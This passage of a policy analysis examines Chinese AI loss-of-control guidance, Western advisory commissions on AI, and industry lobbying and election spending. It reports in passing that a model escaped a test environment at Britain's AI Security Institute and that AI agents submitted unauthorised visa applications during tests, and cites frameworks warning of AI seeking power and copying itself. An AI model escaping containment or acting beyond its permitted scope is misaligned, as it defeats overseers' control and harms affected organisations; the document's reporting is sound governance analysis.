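The possibility that people lose control of AI entered Chinese policy through TC260's framework. In the first edition, in September 2024, TC260 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In the second, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". The government issued a third edition in September, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. All three editions are guidance, so a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

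The authorities have begun to write more specific documents on agents. In guidelines dated 8 May 2026, the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final decision. In June, China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents (Cao 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). Officials have also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks would be the world's first.

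The work has become more urgent. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed the closed test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September the CAC official Wang Lihong called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China relies on developers' duties, official standards, security assessments and outside tests. Unlike Anthropic, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

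On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the planning commission promised safety standards covering models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that he also wants developers to disclose incidents and security flaws, with transition periods to ease the burden. If these standards bind developers before release, they could close the gap that registration leaves.

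On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. One category covers core technology, including model weights, for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures. Companies must register such exports while the proposal is pending, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls unprecedented for a draft. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that the draft does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain and offers other open-source exports automatic licences. Published weights are the hardest to recall, so the proposal would do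 more to keep commercially valuable technology in China than to contain a dangerous model.

### How much the experts decide

The best evidence that outsiders have real influence comes from the earlier rules. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to take dangerous risks. The public was outraged, and within a year the CAC's draft on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers' pay and rest. Technology companies also persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the milder "deep synthesis". Sheehan could trace both ideas from public debate to the text of the rules.

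Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the technology company Baidu, describes such cooperation as normal. In Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice*, he calls China open and collaborative in working with industry on testing, registration and release. He is well placed to know, but as a participant he has an interest in presenting the system favourably.

The other reading is that experts succeed only when their advice fits goals the leadership has already set. Both rules that Sheehan studied began with the party's concern about online content. The first came about because Toutiao, a news app, let an algorithm choose stories that the party wanted to choose itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) finds that regulation has tightened and loosened with economic growth and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. Officials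 cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, then relaxed the rules when the economy weakened and China needed to catch up in AI.

AI companions are a useful test of expert influence because official goals conflicted. The State Council's plan of August 2025 called for faster development of companion apps, and four months later the CAC proposed to restrict them. Experts who warned about dependence could have changed the government's course. But protecting children from addictive technology was already policy, and the final rules still encourage AI companions for the elderly. Existing policy goals explain better than expert warnings why the government acts at all, as the stalled AI law also suggests. Within the limits set by those goals, experts and companies seem to have real influence over definitions, tests and the cost of compliance.

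The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The CAC does not normally publish the comments it receives or explain why it accepted or rejected each one. Researchers have to compare drafts, trace unusual phrases and interview participants, who may exaggerate their own part. Advice that officials rejected in private usually leaves no evidence, so the known cases probably make experts look more successful than they are.

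The system's advantages are speed and reach. The companion rules took effect 200 days after the public draft, and they bound app stores as well as developers. A ministry can also revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. But the people subject to these decisions cannot vote out the officials who make them, and a company has little chance of overturning one in court. The same authorities promote Chinese AI, judge its safety and control what AI systems may say about the authorities themselves. If they register a dangerous model because the country needs it, no independent regulator or opposition party can make them explain the decision.

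## How national commissions and expert forums turn advice into rules

Advisers in democracies also work within limits that politicians set, but outsiders can usually follow what happens to the advice. Governments tend to publish the mandate, the members and the final report, so anyone can compare the recommendations with later laws. Several forums on AI have finished their work, including a US commission on national security, a series of closed meetings in the US Senate, an expert group in California and a drafting committee in India. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report in February 2027.

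### The path of advice

Advice starts with a mandate, which sets the question, the deadline and the recipient. Advice is most likely to become a rule when the question is narrow and comes from someone who can act on the answer. An advisory commission that Congress creates by statute is harder to dissolve than a president's task force. The mandate can also rule out answers in advance. If a government asks how to win a technological race, its advisers are unlikely to recommend slowing down.

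A commission's influence also depends on how its members are chosen. Officials tend to listen to people they appointed, and famous members attract attention, but neither guarantees influence. In 1949 a committee of leading nuclear scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered work on it three months later. A politically mixed membership makes a report harder to dismiss as partisan, but the members may find it harder to agree.

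The members then gather evidence. They are most useful when they learn something the decision-maker does not know, which is difficult with frontier AI because the companies hold much of the information. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, could compel witnesses to testify and hand over documents, but most AI forums rely on people who volunteer evidence.

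Much advice loses its force in drafting. Members who disagree can often agree on a sentence such as "the government should consider stronger oversight", but it gives a legislature nothing to vote on. A draft clause is much easier to adopt because it has to specify who must do what and by when, though that detail also makes it harder for members to agree on.

Delivering a recommendation is mostly a matter of timing. Congressional committees usually write the annual defence bill in spring and early summer, so a proposal that arrives in the autumn may have to wait a year. Adoption then depends on who has the authority to act, since a president can carry out some recommendations alone, while others need a sponsor in Congress and time in committee.

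Most commissions dissolve once they have delivered their report, so nobody is left to follow up on their recommendations. The members of the 9/11 Commission set up a private organisation to do this. In December 2005 they graded the government on their 41 recommendations, with grades including one A-minus, 12 Ds and five Fs.

### The commission that wrote for the defence bill

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, in that year's defence bill. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on six congressional committees each chose one member, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. Most of the other members came from technology companies, research laboratories or the national security agencies, and none was a sitting legislator.

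During 2020, before its final report, the commission sent Congress batches of recommendations, many with draft legal text, in time for the next defence bill. That bill made the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy defence secretary and authorised a steering committee on emerging technology. It also set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics shared computing power and data. Universities had lobbied for this too.

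The final report of March 2021 ran to more than 750 pages and included draft laws and executive orders. Its most expensive proposals made little progress. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and it proposed a new academy to train technologists for government. Congress did neither. Congress quickly approved a group to plan the research resource, and the group published a detailed plan in January 2023, with an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Congress was much slower to fund the resource, and the National Science Foundation started only a pilot.

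The commission met behind closed doors at first, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so citizens could request its records. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also an advisory committee, which federal law generally requires to open its meetings and publish its papers. The commission then held its full meetings in public. This did not visibly reduce its influence, since its first large group of recommendations became law about six months after the second ruling.

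### Nine closed meetings in the Senate

The AI Insight Forums of 2023 had more famous participants and much less effect. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised them with another Democrat and two Republicans. The four senators brought more than 150 people to nine sessions between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, as did union and civil rights leaders. The senators kept the press and public out, hoping for a franker discussion. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology billionaires should not brief Congress in private.

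Schumer's group published a roadmap in May 2024. It contained no draft legislation and mostly encouraged Senate committees to consider problems they already had the power to address. Its main spending target was the $32 billion a year that Schmidt's commission had proposed three years earlier.

Congress then passed only one major federal law on AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, according to the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025*. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The roadmap had raised the issue, but the bill had its own sponsors and the support of victims and the First Lady, so the forums deserve little credit for it. The law does not address frontier developers. In September 2026, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders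 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Congress had still done little to rein in the industry.

Schumer's plans also suffered because his party lost the Senate in November 2024. But a House of Representatives task force of 24 legislators, half from each party, published 89 recommendations in December 2024, and no major law followed those either.

These forums may still have taught some legislators enough to write serious bills later. The House task force's two leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, are now lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But both men knew the subject well before 2024, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them a new reason to act.

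### How a veto led to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The same day, he announced that he would work with outside experts on a better approach. Three of them led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment.

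The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and issued its final report in June without endorsing any bill. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded his new bill, SB 53, to reflect the group's findings. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said the law built on the report.

| What the group advised | What SB 53 does | What the vetoed bill would have done |
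|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose how they manage risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Required developers to publish a safety protocol |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who report serious dangers | Protected them too |
| Government should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers report to the state's emergency office | Sent reports to the attorney general |
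| Outsiders should assess risk, with legal protection for researchers | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Required a yearly independent audit |
| Compute thresholds work best with other measures, and should be adjustable | Combines compute with company revenue; a state agency proposes yearly updates | Combined compute with the cost of training |

The first two columns match nearly every finding to a clause, but the third suggests that the report was less influential than those matches imply. California's legislature had already passed most of these ideas in 2024, and Wiener had put whistleblower protection in SB 53 before the group published its draft. He also proposed audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The final law is therefore weaker on outside assessment than both the report's advice and the bill that Newsom vetoed.

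The group's main contribution was probably political. Newsom could sign a law on frontier models without seeming to reverse himself because respected academics had recommended its approach. Wiener also dropped the provisions that developers had fought hardest, including a requirement that they be able to shut down their models and liability for failing to take reasonable care. The experts made this narrower law possible, but it is hard to show that they made it stronger.

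### India's committees write the policy themselves

The Indian government appointed a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023, under an advisory group led by its principal scientific adviser. The subcommittee's report, published for comment in January 2025, drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July the electronics and IT ministry appointed a second committee, under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to write the final text. The ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025.

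The committee advised against a separate AI law for the time being and recommended relying on existing laws, voluntary measures and three institutions. An AI Governance Group would coordinate the ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise that group, and an AI Safety Institute would do research and testing. The Takshashila Institution wrote in its review of 2025 that efforts to establish the governance group and the safety institute were still under way.

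The draft by Ravindran's committee had an unusually short path to adoption, because the ministry published it as official policy. But much of that policy was not new. A minister had announced the safety institute in January 2025, ten months before the guidelines appeared, and the committee took its seven principles from an earlier report for India's central bank. The ministry developed India's binding rule on labelling AI-generated content separately, proposing it in October 2025, before the guidelines were out, and issuing it in February 2026.

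### Which explanations fit the cases

People who have worked on commissions often attribute success to one of five things: legal text that is ready to pass, legislators among the members, a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, a crisis, or a decision-maker who wants to be able to point to respected advisers when defending a decision.

Another American body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, helps to test these explanations. Congress created it in the same 2018 bill as Schmidt's commission to advise on defending the country against cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators. It turned dozens of its recommendations into draft laws, and about 25 went into the defence bill for 2021.

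| Forum | Draft legal text | Legislators as members | Must-pass bill | Recipient wanted to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI | Yes | No | Yes | Defence committees did | New offices and a task force, but not the large budgets |
| Solarium Commission | Yes | Four | Yes | Defence committees did | Many laws, including a new White House office |
| Senate forums | No | Four senators ran them | No | Majority leader did, then lost his majority | Little legislation |
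| House task force | No | All 24 | No | Unclear | Bills, but no major law |
| California group | No | No | No | Governor did | SB 53 |
| Indian committee | No | No | No | Ministry did | Voluntary guidelines |

The House task force shows that having legislators as members is not enough, and Schmidt's commission succeeded without any. The Solarium legislators probably helped because they could carry finished text into a bill that was certain to get a vote. Both successful American commissions had draft text and a must-pass bill, so we cannot separate the effects of the two from these cases. California and India turned advice into rules without either. A governor or minister who already wants to act can have others write the legal text and does not need to wait for a defence bill.

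A crisis makes politicians more likely to listen to advice, but the effect depends on who keeps up the pressure. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, almost three years after the attacks. Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies five months later, in an election year in which victims' families campaigned for the commission's proposals. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 had produced a White House accord and a task force by October, but no federal statute.

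Of the five explanations, a willing recipient fits the successful cases best. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence that officials wanted to act is that they did. Newsom's announcement on the day of the veto is better evidence because it came a year before the law. Six cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, cannot settle which explanation is right, but they suggest that a commission should find out who will sponsor its proposals before it writes them.

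### Why uptake overstates influence

Uptake is the number of recommendations that a decision-maker adopts divided by all the recommendations that an advisory body made. The Solarium Commission is a convenient example because its former staff kept count in a successor project, CSC 2.0. The commission and its follow-up papers made 82 recommendations. In 2024 the project rated 48% of them, or about 39, as implemented:

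39 ÷ 82 = 48%

The project rated about 26 more as nearing implementation. Including these raises uptake to 65 of 82 recommendations, or 79%. A year later, the share it considered fully implemented had fallen to 35%, about 29 recommendations, even though the commission's influence on the original laws had not changed. The share fell partly because the government had cut cybersecurity staff and budgets.

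People who worked on the proposals also scored them, and the category "nearing implementation" gives them plenty of discretion. To its credit, CSC 2.0 published the decline. But a commission that wants to show its value has an incentive to count a weakened clause as a success, so the test would be better if outsiders defined what counts as adoption before the first bill passes.

The formula also gives every recommendation the same weight. Schmidt's commission wanted the United States to affirm that people would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon did so in 2022, but human control was already American practice, and affirming it cost almost nothing. That recommendation would count as much as the one for $32 billion in research funding, which Congress never provided. An advisory body can therefore raise its score by asking for more studies, strategies and coordinating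 committees.

The hardest problem is working out what would have happened without the advice. Companies and legislators were already campaigning for semiconductor subsidies when Schmidt's commission backed them, and India's minister had announced the safety institute before the committee recommended it. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 of the Solarium Commission's 39 successes were easy and another 15 would have become law anyway. Meaningful uptake would then fall to 15 of 82 recommendations, or 18%.

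Counting adopted recommendations can occasionally understate influence too. A count made in 2020 would have missed ideas from the EU's expert group that later became binding in the AI Act. To trace influence properly, a researcher has to compare the advice with earlier bills, follow the wording through each draft and ask the people who wrote the law where a clause came from.

### The Super Intelligence Force

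Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after AI companies signed the White House accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton's post exists because the 9/11 Commission proposed a single head for the intelligence agencies. He also serves on a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office the Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended creating.

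The mandate favours fast development. In the announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump told the group to protect Americans' interests and to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI. The group will examine the risks and recommend a role for the federal government, but Clayton has already said that "the risk of not being first is high". Advisers who share that view could recommend mandatory incident reports, but they would be unlikely to recommend the slowdown that several company heads requested in September.

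The group should also consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This makes it quicker to act on advice that a president can carry out alone, but gives Congress no formal role in the process.

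The leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The deadline is 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the count starts with Trump's announcement. At the same meeting, the leaders commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026).

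The open-meetings law that applied to Schmidt's commission probably does not apply to the Force, because it exempts groups made up entirely of full-time federal officials. It does generally apply to the science advisers, most of whom come from outside government. There may therefore be a better public record of their report than of the decisions based on it.

The Force's powers are unclear because its leaders talk like regulators. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton called the government the "cop on the beat". But *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the group has no statutory authority, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it simply as a group of advisers.

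Its first case shows how the two can overlap. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the incident prompted the Force's first "action". Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, repair their systems and prevent it from happening again. The Force's leaders also warned all AI companies not to report such incidents late.

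Anthropic could not be sure refusing was safe. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, Michael works for a large customer, and the government had already restricted Anthropic's models once that year. Bracewell notes that the Justice Department's new AI task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The Force cannot fine anyone, but its members and their colleagues can use laws they already administer against a company. A company in this position may follow advice that no court would enforce, without getting the hearing or written reasons that usually come with an order.

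Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Clayton says the group is considering mandatory reporting. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for such reports, and members discussed how banks, energy companies and other essential businesses could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Existing legal protection for sharing cyber threat information was due to expire in December. An extension would be easy to recommend, but only Congress can grant it, not the president.

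By early December, the group's results were mostly procedural. It had commissioned the report and agreed with the companies on the accord's deadlines. Officials also told the companies that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, with the Force offering voluntary guidance. Clayton is a former chairman of the securities regulator, where he oversaw the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Nguyen also expects the Force to consider whether new laws or executive action should back the arrangement. He suggests that a national laboratory experienced in testing AI, such as Sandia, should help decide what the companies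 measure.

High uptake of the Force's recommendations might not show that it had much influence. Trump appointed officials who answer to him, and they know that he dislikes regulation. If they propose only what he already intends to do, he can adopt everything. A proposal for mandatory reporting would be a better test, particularly if it included penalties and Trump asked Congress to pass it. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The September accord moved towards letting the companies police themselves, so his preferences are not entirely fixed.

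### The case for another commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary, wants Congress to set up its own bipartisan commission on AI risk and give it six months to produce a first report (Baird (2026), *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, published in October). The members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and people from AI companies, other businesses and public-interest groups.

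Baird would have the commission decide what government should do about AI risk and which abilities government lacks. The commission would also define the duties of developers and of the businesses that use their models, along with ways to enforce them, and design a system for sharing information between companies, agencies and allies. Finally, it would consider which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

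Baird's main precedents come from intelligence policy. After the Cold War, some members of Congress questioned whether the country still needed the CIA, and a commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force on how agencies should share information. She writes that agencies began to use the task force's advice before the 9/11 Commission took up the ideas and Congress made them law.

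The precedents support Baird's argument less strongly than she suggests. The first commission reported in 1996, and the attacks five years later showed that identifying the threat had not prepared the agencies for it. Baird is also assessing the influence of a project she led. The Markle example is still useful because it shows that a private group can do the groundwork while politicians argue about a commission.

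One objection to a commission is that it would give Congress a respectable reason to wait. Several bills already exist. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior Commerce Department post with the power to license independent assessors, and the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation could not be rushed. A legislator who agrees with him could vote for a commission and then oppose every bill until the commission reports.

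The timetable strengthens the objection. Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to legislate by spring, but it first meets on 3 January 2027, and six months from then is early July. Appointing members also takes time. Schmidt's commission first met about seven months after Congress created it, and the 9/11 Commission published its final report 20 months after the law that created it.

Baird would let Congress wait on some measures but have it immediately require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review. To agree on those two measures, Congress would have to settle some of the hardest questions a commission would face. If it cannot agree, the commission could start work with no new safeguards in place.

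Senator Ben Ray Luján wants a committee of senators instead. He thinks task forces and working groups have helped legislators learn but cannot replace a permanent institution that builds expertise and oversees the industry (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego made a similar request. The committee's members would still be there to follow up after the first report. It would not necessarily speed up legislation, because Luján wants it to complement the existing committees, which would keep control over bills.

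Congress could reduce the delay by putting Baird's commission in a law that also imposes an immediate requirement, such as incident reports from frontier developers. The commission could then study questions for which no good draft text exists yet, including the terms of an agreement with China. It would help if the commission had a deadline tied to the defence bill, a duty to supply draft clauses, and a small staff that stayed on for two years to check what happened to those clauses.

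## Who sits in the forums

The advice of a commission like Baird's would depend partly on how many seats companies and public-interest groups each got, and on who supplied the evidence.

### Counting members and witnesses

Companies can end up with most of the seats. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on protecting essential services. Thirteen members were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Trump administration dismissed the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

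Participants in congressional hearings have been somewhat more mixed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She writes that ten of sixteen participants (63%) came from industry, but also that 21 people testified, which would make the industry share 48%. The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as both academics and industry.

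Leach also compared what witnesses and senators said. Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. He also dismissed a pause in AI development because he did not think it would happen. These examples show that senators and executives spoke in similar terms, but not that the senators got their views from the executives.

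Counting people by sector tells us little about what they argue. In September 2025 Republicans called three witnesses to a House hearing on pre-emption, two from think tanks and one from a university. All three supported pre-emption, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), though none would be counted as industry. Sector labels can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues list NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, among the civil society groups that reviewed their report.

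Anyone can send a written comment when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2,664 most substantial of 13,698 comments on 40 federal notices about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than others did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments.

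But citing more evidence does not necessarily bring more influence. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies acted on the evidence, and they cite earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also excluded more than 10,000 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, so their results provide little evidence about ordinary citizens.

### How companies influence policy

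In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has therefore not captured them.

In January and February 2024 the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

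| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Officials use a company's own safety policy as the starting point for a law |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 | Executives meet legislators privately or at dinners |
| Influence over academic research | 10 | A company funds a laboratory or lends it computing power |
| Controlling information | 9 | A developer withholds details of its training data |
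| Status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous executive or engineer |
| Influence over the media | 7 | A company sponsors articles or co-hosts events |

Agenda-setting is hard to observe because it often happens before anyone drafts a bill. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that companies like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The White House accord could have a similar effect, because if Congress sets out to turn it into law, the debate will start from a text the companies have already accepted.

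A company can influence research by funding academics who already agree with it, which helps their views reach more people without paying anyone to change their mind.

People also move between governments and companies. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer went to Microsoft, later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed forums. The experts disagreed about how much such moves matter, and governments need people who understand the industry.

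Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak or no regulation. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which is the classic form of capture. The interviews are useful early evidence, but the sample was small and not random, and it left out the developers, who might have described their role differently.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead examined 100 news articles published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. Arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common, which agrees with what the experts said about agenda-setting. However, the study counts cases that journalists reported and does not measure how often they changed a policy.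 A sincere and correct warning about a bad rule could also count as a case.

### Lobbying and election money

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying the federal government, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

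Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown from at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Larger technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the latest quarter, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

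Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not necessarily what it wanted. OpenAI's filings mention oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for sharing information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that neither the subjects nor the amounts spent show that a company changed a decision.

AI money also went into the November elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks took opposite sides on regulation. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

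| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Democratic primary in New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

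Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost by 35% to 39%, although his side spent more. Leading the Future's higher success rate is also weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

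Money can affect legislators even when it doesn't decide elections. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might avoid sponsoring a similar bill. Donors who want no new law also have an easier task than those who want one, since 41 senators can block most bills. Public anger works against this influence, and Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

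Neither network represents the public neutrally. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million Public First Action raised came from Anthropic, a company the proposed rules would cover. Officials should check Anthropic's proposals as carefully as those of its opponents, even though its support for regulation may be sincere.

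### Why officials still need developers

Only the companies know certain facts, such as which models they are training and how much compute they use, and Wiblin wants Congress to ask about both. Legislators who do not hear from developers may also require a test that nobody knows how to run, or set a threshold that engineers can easily avoid.

Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is inevitable and often desirable. The former congressional staffer recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who had worked on cybercrime in government. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer. Officials can separate the two more easily if they also hear from people who do not work for the industry.

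Companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the New York primary, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which several of its competitors accepted. Officials can use one company's knowledge to test another's claims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might also try to steer an AI regulator, because AI threatens their interests.

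Disagreement among the companies protects the public less on issues where they want the same thing. Few developers would gain from stricter liability, and six competitors signed an accord that lets each choose its own auditor. The companies' knowledge is a good reason for officials to question them and demand documents, but it does not justify giving them most of the seats.

### Canada's disputed consultation

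In October 2025 Canada gave a task force and the public 31 days to contribute ideas for a new AI strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) called this a "national sprint" and said the task force included people from industry, universities and civil society. The task force's 28 members wrote 32 reports, according to the industry department, ISED.

Many groups rejected Canada's process for developing its AI strategy in an open letter to the ministers and the task force, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). In the text published by PEN Canada, they objected that the task force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups and that the public survey used leading questions. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) counted more than 160 signatories and complained that AI, not officials, was assessing the survey responses.

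Another coalition called the task force "industry-dominated", which is a characterization rather than a count of members. Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* notes that a public-sector union and the First Nations Technology Council both had seats. Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government also added a Black law student after Black scholars complained. Groups appointed late, as in this case, join after others have already set the questions.

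Critics boycotted the consultation and set up their own, open until March 2026. A boycott makes it harder for a government to claim broad support, but it also keeps the critics' evidence out of the official record. Joining would not have guaranteed influence either. Federica Marconi, an Italian researcher interviewed in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, says civil society groups in international forums may likewise have a seat without shaping the decision.

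### Four remedies

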